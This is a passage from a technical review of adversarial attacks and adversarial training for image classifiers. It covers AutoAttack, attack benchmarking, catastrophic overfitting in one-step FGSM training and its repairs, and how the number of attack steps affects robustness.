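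Counting successes at intermediate steps takes almost no extra computation, and it matters for attacks with a fixed step size. In the two-pixel example, it would let BIM return the better of its two points regardless of the number of steps.

A very simple attack broke another group of three networks, two of which used low-precision arithmetic. The original paper reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average, and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.031 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so accuracy at ε = 0.1 can be at most 1.5%, and the reported 13.5% was at least 12 points too high.

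These defences do not represent adversarial training in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, and many add an unusual component that happens to interfere with gradients. Several combined a new component with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the component keeps the inner search from finding adversarial examples during training, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

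### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. But few researchers have time to design a new attack for every network they want to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein offered a partial solution, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

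Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, or Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, while APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. It also adds momentum, so each move depends partly on the previous one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that the user therefore has to choose only the number of steps. The ensemble's evaluation went wrong largely because of its step size, and APGD makes that kind of mistake less likely.

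In the two-pixel example, shrinking steps would let BIM settle at the highest point of the diagonal, but not leave the diagonal. Momentum can't help it leave either, because every earlier move was also along the diagonal.

The first version of APGD in AutoAttack maximises cross-entropy, as BIM and PGD usually do. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, where logits are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Write z_y for the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) for the highest and third-highest of all the scores. Then

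$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score. Its denominator keeps the loss from changing when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. For the network with scores 2, 1 and 0, DLR is (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 200 gives (200 − 400)/(400 − 0), which is also −0.5, so the attack still has a usable gradient where cross-entropy has none. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, which also avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and misclassification.

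The other two attacks are less like PGD. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, searches for the smallest successful perturbation and targets one wrong class at a time. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it, but it is usually the weakest of the four on networks with useful gradients.

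Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that contain no randomness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one defence. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight. The original papers had therefore seriously overstated the robustness of about a quarter of the defences.

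Those totals mix adversarially trained networks with other kinds of defences, so they don't show how well PGD does against networks trained with it. A multi-step gradient attack can come very close to AutoAttack, as Robey and colleagues' BETA did on strong CIFAR-10 defences. But BETA does not maximise cross-entropy, so its success may not carry over to ordinary PGD.

Shortening AutoAttack also makes little difference on some networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced it from 100 steps to 40 and left out the FAB attack, which had been ineffective against these networks. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full version. By comparison, increasing PGD from 50 steps to 250 halved the accuracy of the ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

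### How close BIM comes to the best known attack

Ranking BIM against other attacks requires testing them all on the same networks with the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set with five networks and 5,000 ImageNet images with four. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward or backward passes through the network per image.

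They scored the attacks by how small their successful perturbations were. For each image, they took the smallest one that any attack had found. These distances give a curve of accuracy against ε for an imaginary best attack, which always matches the winner. Let A* be the area under that curve, A the area under the curve of the attack in question, ρ the network's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ the smallest ε at which the best attack breaks every image. The score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, is

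$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

Suppose two images are classified correctly and their smallest known perturbations are 0.02 and 0.04. The best curve stays at 100% up to 0.02 and at 50% up to 0.04, so A* = 0.03. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.03 and 0.04 has A = 0.035, so its optimality is (0.04 − 0.035)/(0.04 − 0.03), or 50%. The attack matches the smallest known perturbation on the second image but needs one 1.5 times as large on the first.

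On CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm, targeted APGD had the highest average optimality at 97.6%, followed by ordinary APGD at 97.5%, BIM at 94.6% and PGD at 93.2%. FGSM scored 62.9%. On ImageNet, targeted APGD again scored highest, at 99.2%, and BIM scored 98%, slightly above ordinary APGD.

One CIFAR-10 network differs greatly from the other four, which can't be seen from the averages. The "best single attack" in every row of the table is a version of APGD.

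| CIFAR-10 network | Best single attack | BIM | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 56.2% |
| Certified training | 97.8% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8% | 98.0% | 95.9% | 60.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95.8% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 51.8% |

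On the two adversarially trained networks, BIM was less than two points behind the best attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, which obscures its gradients, it was more than 12 points behind. Gradient masking affected some attacks far more than BIM. One implementation of FAB scored 98.4% on the second adversarially trained network and 0.6% on the k-winners-take-all network.

These results support the use of BIM on adversarially trained networks more strongly than the argument about meshes does. FGSM was far behind on both, and BIM nearly matched attacks with adaptive steps and separate targets. But the score compares an attack only with the best of the others, so an adversarial example that every attack missed would not count against any of them. The score also averages over many values of ε, so an attack with a high score could still do poorly at the ε used for training.

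In Foolbox, a library that contains both attacks, BIM scored slightly higher than PGD on all five CIFAR-10 networks, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with ATDA. But Cinà and colleagues used each library's default settings, so the two attacks may differ in more than their starting point, and BIM's lead should not be read as evidence against random starts.

Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attacks. On the normally trained network, five versions of PGD scored between 77.4% and 96.9%, whereas BIM was only 1.1 points behind the leader. APGD averaged 97.5% on CIFAR-10 in the original code but 77.5% in ART, another library. ART runs five random starts by default instead of one, and Cinà and colleagues found that these used up the computation budget before the attack could try smaller perturbations. Restarts can therefore weaken an attack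 when the budget is fixed.

The loss mattered as well. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 39.1%, and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy by default while AdvLib used DLR, though they didn't test whether this explains the whole gap.

The Brendel–Bethge attack, which had broken the last images in the ensemble study, ranked near the bottom. Its Foolbox version scored 32% on CIFAR-10 and produced an adversarial example for only 42.9% of images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack depends on a good starting image. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to supply one, but the default settings apparently often failed to find one. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to which attack will break a particular defence. In the AAAI 2025 version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues recommend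 testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid overly optimistic results.

The strongest attacks in the L-infinity ranking are multi-step gradient methods. APGD follows the same basic procedure as PGD and improves on it by using a better step size and loss. Cinà and colleagues found that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and that in nearly all of the high-ranking ones, including BIM, the length of each step did not depend on the size of the gradient.

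Mądry and colleagues' conjecture therefore holds up fairly well on networks trained the way they proposed, at least against the attacks tried so far. The ensemble shows that it doesn't extend to every defence. It also concerns only attacks on the same loss, so PGD's results on cross-entropy guarantee nothing against an attacker who maximises a score gap instead.

BIM also used far more computation in the ranking than is practical during training. To find the smallest perturbation, Cinà and colleagues ran it about ten times per image with different values of ε, at roughly 100 steps per run, and kept the best result. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps and took the attack's final point.

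## Training on one-step examples: failures and repairs

Training on a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each image needs seven passes through the network to find the perturbation and one more to update the weights. FGSM needs only two passes in total, so researchers have tried many times to train on one-step examples. The early attempts failed badly, and those failures are probably the best practical argument for multi-step attacks, but the success of many later attempts weakens that argument.

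### Early failures

In their ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network called Inception v3 on a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. The attack pushes the image towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

Against this attack, with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%. But the network was no better against multi-step attacks. Its accuracy under BIM was 23.2%, compared with 25.9% for a normally trained network. Under a multi-step version of the least-likely-class attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the normally trained network.

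A network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had attacked with ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked if the network is right when the attack uses the correct label and wrong when it doesn't. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label by a simple rule, so the perturbation contains information about the label that a network can learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the least-likely-class attack or a multi-step attack, whose output they presume is less predictable.

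On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary, FGSM and PGD training, with ε = 8 on the same scale. These are the results for the larger of their two networks.

| Training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to label leaking. That can't be the full explanation, because the ImageNet network, whose training attack never used the correct label, was just as weak against BIM.

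The problem was not visible in the training loss. On the smaller network, the average loss on attacked training images was 0.0115 with FGSM training and 1.11 with PGD training, even though the FGSM-trained network had no robustness at all. Its loss was low only because the attack had stopped working. Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small, since the loss is then often close to linear in the box and FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD.

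Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how training can disable the attack. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples either because the box contains no high-loss points or because the loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there leads to a harmless point. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, and they looked for it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained.

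They first compared the one-step attack with a multi-step attack, because the true maximum loss was unknown. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that the multi-step attack found on a normally trained Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper's wording is "within 19%", but it treats the drop to 7% as a deterioration, so the figure must be a share of the maximum.) The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients' average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but they now pointed in unhelpful directions.

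Another test shows that the attack itself had become weaker. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step examples on the normally and adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, then tested them on Inception v4, which had no adversarial training. The error rate was 39.2% on examples from the normally trained version and 31.1% on examples from the adversarially trained version. If training had only taught the network to resist FGSM-like perturbations, those perturbations should still have worked equally well on Inception v4.

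They also tried starting the attack with a random step. The adversarially trained network's error rate was 26.6% under the one-step attack, 58.3% under two gradient steps of half the size, and 64.8% under a random half-step followed by a gradient half-step. Close to the original image, a random direction was therefore more useful to the attacker than the gradient. BIM begins with the gradient at the original image, which may be why it did so much worse than PGD against the ATDA networks of Liu and colleagues.

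Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on one-step examples computed on other, fixed networks, since training can't weaken an attack on a network that doesn't change. This made their ImageNet networks harder to fool with images computed on other networks, but not robust to multi-step attacks computed on the trained networks themselves.

### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

In the simplest version of FGSM training, each update uses images that FGSM has moved by the full ε from the originals. Accuracy under PGD rises for many epochs (passes over the training data), as it would in PGD training, then suddenly collapses and can drop to 0%. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found this in *Fast is better than free* and named it catastrophic overfitting.

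*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) follows a 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images peaked around epoch 15 and began to collapse around epoch 23. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly during such a collapse. As in the comparison by Mądry and colleagues, someone who measured accuracy only under the training attack would think the network was improving.

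The collapse also happens on the training images, unlike robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline on test images. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect it by periodically running PGD on a small batch of training images, and stop training when accuracy dropped.

The Frank-Wolfe study found a warning that takes less computation. At each step, the Frank-Wolfe attack moves part of the way towards the corner of the box given by the signs of the gradient. The attack ends far from the original image if the signs stay the same, because the steps add up, and closer to it if they keep changing, because the steps partly cancel out. The average distance fell sharply when accuracy under PGD did, and two steps of the attack were enough to detect the collapse, even though they fooled the network on only 16% of images.

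Wong and colleagues found that small changes to FGSM could prevent the collapse. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
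| Perturbation left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | not listed | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best one-step run took about 12 minutes, and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as equally effective, although FGSM scored 4.6 points lower in their own results. Still, just adding a random starting point and slightly increasing the step size raised FGSM training's robust accuracy from 0% to 46%.

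Random-start FGSM training can produce real robustness, at least on a small network. Wong and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with ε = 0.3, one with random-start FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, and checked both at ε = 0.1 with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues. The solver proved 96.8% of test images robust on the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% on the PGD-trained one. It could not finish at ε = 0.3, where accuracy under PGD attack was 88.77% for the FGSM-trained network and 89.90% for the PGD-trained one.

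### Errors inside the box

A popular explanation of the collapse is that FGSM training uses only perturbations of the maximum size. This resembles the argument that BIM is better because it reaches a mesh of points throughout the box. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) give this explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They found that a collapsed network can correctly classify an image with the full FGSM perturbation but misclassify it with a smaller perturbation in the same direction.

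Training doesn't prevent this if it only uses the end of the line from the original image to the FGSM corner. The network can be right there but wrong halfway along, and the error doesn't add to the training loss. An attack that takes four steps of ε/4 in the same direction passes through the midpoint and can find the error.

Other observations fit this explanation. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that large perturbations harm a robust network more than small ones, but that small ones do more harm after the collapse, which happens almost within a single epoch. The step sizes in the table fit too. Training collapses with a step of 2ε, which takes every pixel to its limit wherever it starts, but works with a step of 1.25ε, which leaves about 38% of pixels short of the limit.

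Wong and colleagues also conclude that the training examples need to span the entire box, and they use this to explain an earlier failure. Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on their attack with a random half-step, and it scored over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under PGD. Two half-steps leave each pixel at −ε, 0 or ε from its original value, so the training examples included no values in between.

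Training on perturbation values between 0 and ±ε may help, but it can't be necessary, because Free adversarial training succeeds with only −ε, 0 and ε. This method carries the perturbation over from one update to the next. In the version that Wong and colleagues give, the perturbation starts at zero and each step has size ε. A pixel's perturbation at ε can only stay there, because of clipping, or return to 0, so it never takes an intermediate value. Their Free-trained network still kept 46.18% accuracy under PGD.

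### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, explain catastrophic overfitting without relying on coverage. They found that when it occurs, the gradient at the original image stops aligning with the gradients at other points in the box. The loss is then no longer close to linear, so FGSM can't reliably predict the worst corner.

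They tested this by adding a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the gradients aligned during FGSM training:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$$

The average is over training images and random points in the box. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients always point the same way and 2 if they always point in opposite directions. Training minimises the loss on FGSM examples plus λΩ, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

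In the earlier two-pixel example, the loss gradient is (1, 0.2) on the near side of the line, which contains the original image, and (−1, −1.8) on the far side. The cosine between them is about −0.65, so a random point on the far side contributes 1.65 to the penalty's average and one on the near side contributes nothing. The far side makes up 24.5% of the box, so the penalty is about 0.40. On a linear loss, where FGSM is exact, the penalty would be zero.

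In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse, worked at larger values of ε, and narrowed the gap to training with ten-step PGD. Since FGSM from the original image still moves every pixel to its limit, these results suggest that training does not have to include points inside the box.

The experiment is also more informative than a drawing of a distorted network, because it tests whether changing the suspected cause removes the collapse. However, a gradient penalty could affect training in other ways.

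The two explanations overlap. If a network classifies the original image and the full FGSM perturbation correctly but makes an error halfway between them, the score gap in favour of a wrong class must rise and then fall along the line. Its slope changes sign, so the gradients differ. The errors that Kim and colleagues found are therefore a special case of lost linearity. But gradients can also differ without causing an error along the FGSM line, and then training on smaller steps along that line wouldn't help.

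A warning sign of catastrophic overfitting is that, before it begins, the attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such attacked images abnormal. FGSM's jump to (1, 1) in the two-pixel example would count, since the loss falls from 0 to −1.6. On a linear loss, no image could be abnormal, because an FGSM step always raises the loss unless the gradient is zero.

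*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the gradient at each image and trained on each subset separately. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. If the linear approximation is failing, we would expect larger steps to make collapse more likely, because the approximation's error grows with distance.

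Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, cast doubt on the need for GradAlign's penalty. They first aligned the network's class scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then removed the alignment altogether and found that the random noise GradAlign adds to the images was enough to prevent the collapse. Local linearity might still be necessary even though explicit alignment isn't, because training on noisy copies of an image could make the loss smoother around that image without any penalty.

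Newer papers describe the collapse in other ways. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever it sees a trigger pattern. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, which is close to the older idea of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift, as its title indicates.

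These explanations may be compatible, and some may describe consequences of the collapse rather than its cause. Researchers have not settled on one.

### Repairs that keep one gradient step

The random start of Wong and colleagues is the simplest repair, but it isn't obvious why it works. It may work by making the perturbation smaller. After a random start, a step of size ε and clipping, half of the pixels reach the limit and the others are spread evenly between their original values and the limit. Pixels therefore move an average of 0.75ε in the direction of the gradient sign, instead of ε, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

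N-FGSM makes it hard to believe that this is the full story. In this method, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), the noise can be larger than ε, and the attack doesn't clip the result back into the norm ball:

$$x' = x+\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-k,k]$$

With k = 2ε and α = ε, for example, N-FGSM can move a pixel 3ε from its original value. The average movement in the direction of the gradient sign is the full ε, as in plain FGSM. Yet N-FGSM is one of the standard remedies for the collapse that plain FGSM suffers, which suggests that shrinking the perturbation is not the only way random starts help.

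N-FGSM also fits poorly with the idea that good training needs a good inner search. Many of its training points lie outside the norm ball, so they can't be the worst points within it. *Make Some Noise* treats the noise as data augmentation (varying the training images to help the network generalise) rather than as part of the attack.

Kim and colleagues' repair, which follows from their explanation, tests several smaller perturbations along the FGSM direction and trains on the smallest one that fools the network, or on the full perturbation if none does. The tests need only the network's output, so the method still computes one attack gradient. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that training with a larger ε helped this method but not plain or random-start FGSM, because both of those collapsed. The paper's own method, which encourages local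 linearity, gave more robust networks than Kim and colleagues' method.

GradAlign is also suited to larger values of ε, but it slows FGSM training by a factor of about three because it requires differentiating a gradient. If FGSM training takes two passes per image, GradAlign takes the equivalent of about six, enough to train with a five-step attack. The penalty in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* is meant to avoid this slowdown. It discourages the network from producing abnormal examples, and its reported overhead is negligible.

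A method from 2025 changes the direction of the step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) blames gradient concentration, where a few pixels account for most of the gradient. The sign function ignores this. The method chooses its step as if the limit applied to an Lp norm instead of the L-infinity norm. For a linear loss with gradient g, the best direction is then

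$$\delta_i\;\propto\;\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

The formula gives the FGSM direction for very large p, where the exponent is close to zero, and the gradient direction at p = 2. With the gradient (1, 0.2) from the two-pixel example, the second pixel moves as far as the first under FGSM, 45% as far at p = 3 and 20% as far at p = 2. The method adjusts p according to how concentrated the gradient is. One measure of concentration it uses is the participation ratio, which estimates how many pixels effectively share the gradient.

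The paper reports no collapse at ε = 8/255 in any configuration it tested. In a benchmark that uses the same architecture and protocol for every method, training took 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM training, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 49.62%, within half a point of the best one-step methods. That accuracy comes from a version with a noisy start and an additional consistency term, not from the "noiseless" method in the paper's title.

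The best one-step methods in that benchmark reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD attack Wong and colleagues used when they reported 46%. We can't credit the improvement to the repairs alone, because the networks and training schedules also differ. Such differences make results hard to compare across much of the literature, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating fast adversarial training.

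### Spreading the steps over training

Training can also keep several attack steps but spread them across successive weight updates. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) does this by computing the gradients with respect to the image and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch m times, and on each repeat it uses these gradients to move the perturbation by an FGSM step and update the weights. It then carries the perturbation over to the next batch, even though the images are different. It makes m times fewer passes over the data to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training.

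| Repeats per batch (m) | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, ten restarts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 minutes |
| 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 minutes |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 minutes |
| 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 minutes |

More repeats give the attack more steps on nearly the same network, and robustness improves up to m = 8 repeats. Free training was far faster than PGD training at the time, which took about 4,966 minutes on the hardware Wong and colleagues used. But most of that advantage disappeared when they gave both methods a better learning-rate schedule and faster arithmetic. Each then took about 17 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD attack, and random-start FGSM training took about six.

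Liu and colleagues' SIM is similar, but it spreads an image's steps over successive epochs instead of successive repeats of a batch. With steps of ε/10, a pixel takes at least ten epochs to reach its limit. The network changes throughout, so the final perturbation combines gradients from many versions of it. SIM must also store a perturbation for every training image. For CIFAR-10, this is about 150 million numbers, which is manageable, but the total grows with the number and size of the images.

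In its developers' own tests on CIFAR-10, SIM took up to 76.03% less time than training with BIM or PGD, and lost less than 3.78% in test accuracy. It beat ATDA by 35.67% in accuracy and took 19.14% less time, but this is weak evidence for SIM because ATDA had already failed badly against multi-step attacks.

The comparison with BIM is more interesting because it comes from the same paper as the "best mimic" claim. SIM never completes a multi-step search against any single network. If it still scores less than four points below BIM, running a full BIM search at every update matters less than the claim suggests.

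### Whether training needs a multi-step search

The successful repairs show that robust training doesn't require several attack steps per update, but they don't show that an inaccurate inner search is enough. When a network's gradients agree throughout the box, one FGSM step comes close to the worst point. GradAlign encourages this agreement, which makes the one-step search accurate. FGSM training without a repair fails because it gradually produces a network on which FGSM no longer works.

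The attack therefore needs to search well on the network that training produces, and its results on the initial network are a poor guide to whether it will. The repeated gradient steps in BIM and PGD, and PGD's random start, make it harder for training to make the attack ineffective.

Either attack can fail in principle, because a degenerate minimum can exist for any attack that isn't exact if the network is flexible enough to have a low loss wherever the attack ends and a high loss elsewhere. Larger boxes make this more likely for attacks with few steps. At ε = 16/255, each step of a two-step attack is 8/255, as long as the single step with which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed. The two-step attack can correct its direction only once, when it computes the second gradient.

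There is less evidence on few-step training than on FGSM. *SORA* describes catastrophic overfitting as "more prevalently" a problem of single-step training, which implies that it can also occur with more steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also observed it in Free training, even though that method carries its perturbation through several updates. The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues and of Wong and colleagues avoided a collapse at ε = 8/255 with seven steps. These results don't show that two or three steps would be enough at twice the radius, so a network trained that way needs regular checks with a longer attack.

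## Does a stronger search during training give a more robust network?

A few attack steps are often enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but most training recipes use seven or ten. If BIM and PGD work because they come close to the optimal search, training with an attack that comes closer should make the network more robust. Researchers can test this by changing only the training attack and measuring each network's robustness against the same strong attack.

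### What each step costs

*Adversarial Training for Free!* notes that training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The table shows the computation for a typical CIFAR-10 run of 78,000 updates, measured in pairs of one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack steps | Pairs of passes per update | Pairs in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 78,000 |
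| 1 | 2 | 156,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 234,000 |
| 7 | 8 | 624,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 858,000 |

Measured training time also grows linearly with the number of steps. *TAET* (2025), which studies datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others, reports 54 seconds per epoch with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. Each extra step adds about 6.2 seconds, and the rest of the epoch takes about 23 seconds, so going from 10 steps to 40 more than triples the training time.

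### Adding steps

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) compares copies of the same 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 16 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, both with and without 500,000 extra photographs labelled by another network. It tests every copy against two versions of APGD and a third attack that targets each wrong class separately, using 100 or 200 steps and several restarts.

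| Training steps | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

More steps gave a more robust network every time, but the gains shrank quickly. Going from 2 steps to 10 takes 3.7 times as much computation and gains about three points without the extra photographs. Going from 10 to 16 takes 55% more computation and gains half a point. That half point is uncertain because the ten-step figure is an average over ten runs that varied by about 0.23 points, while the sixteen-step figure comes from the better of two runs.

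The one-step network's low clean accuracy suggests that its training collapsed. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, which in a collapsed run would come from early in training.

The table doesn't isolate the benefit of a finer search, because the step size changes along with the number of steps. With 1, 2 or 4 steps, the attack can move a pixel by at most 10/255 in total. Moving a pixel from one limit to the other takes 16/255, so from a random start only 62.5% of pixels can reach a given limit. This share rises to about 89% with eight steps of 0.007, and to 100% with ten. Some of the gain between four and ten steps may therefore come from the longer reach. Going from two to four steps, which doesn't change the reach, added only 0.16 points without the extra photographs, but 1.56 with them.

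One-step training also seems to give a more robust network when the attack moves pixels closer to the limit, as long as training doesn't collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* compares the accuracy of four one-step methods under AutoAttack, using the same architecture as Gowal and colleagues. At ε = 4/255, plain FGSM training reached 61.58% and random-start FGSM training only 54.85%, probably because the random start weakened the attack by leaving many pixels short of the limit. At ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0%. The best of the four methods reached 42.43%, five points below two-step PGD in the table above, though the training schedules may differ.

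*TAET* reports a much larger benefit from extra steps. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 19.77% with 5 training steps to 31.17% with 10. However, the ten-step network's accuracy was 60.22% under a Carlini–Wagner attack but only 40.64% under FGSM, which is usually a far weaker attack. At least one of the attacks may not have worked properly, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### Changing what the attack maximises

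Cross-entropy can be highest at a point the network classifies correctly, so an attack that maximises the margin loss ought to be better for training. Gowal and colleagues tested this by changing only the loss in the inner search. They also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move from those on the clean image.

| Loss the training attack maximises | Accuracy under 40-step PGD on the margin loss | Accuracy under the stronger attacks |
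|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| KL divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% |

The margin loss looked best under the weaker attack, but under the stronger ones it was two points worse than cross-entropy, and more than three points worse with the extra photographs. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. However, training with Robey and colleagues' BETA, which also maximises the margin, brought a small gain, perhaps because gradient masking is less likely to make an attack fail when it targets each wrong class separately.

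Training with a larger ε can also make the network more robust. Gowal and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 50.80% to 51.81% by training at 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255. That is twice the gain they got by increasing the attack from 10 steps to 16, and it needs no extra computation. As with N-FGSM, though, many of the training points lie outside the original 8/255 box, so the gain doesn't come from approximating the optimal search more closely.

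Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, gave each image its own limit:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha d_i}$$

Here d is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, and α controls how much the limits vary. With α = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, an image with d = 0.7 gets a limit of about 11.4/255, and a misclassified image with d = −0.3 gets about 6.9/255. They report better robustness with three training methods, and argue that PGD has more trouble finding good maxima around images the network classifies confidently. But a larger box can contain a higher loss, so an attack may reach a higher loss there without searching any better. These results therefore can't show whether the original search was too weak.

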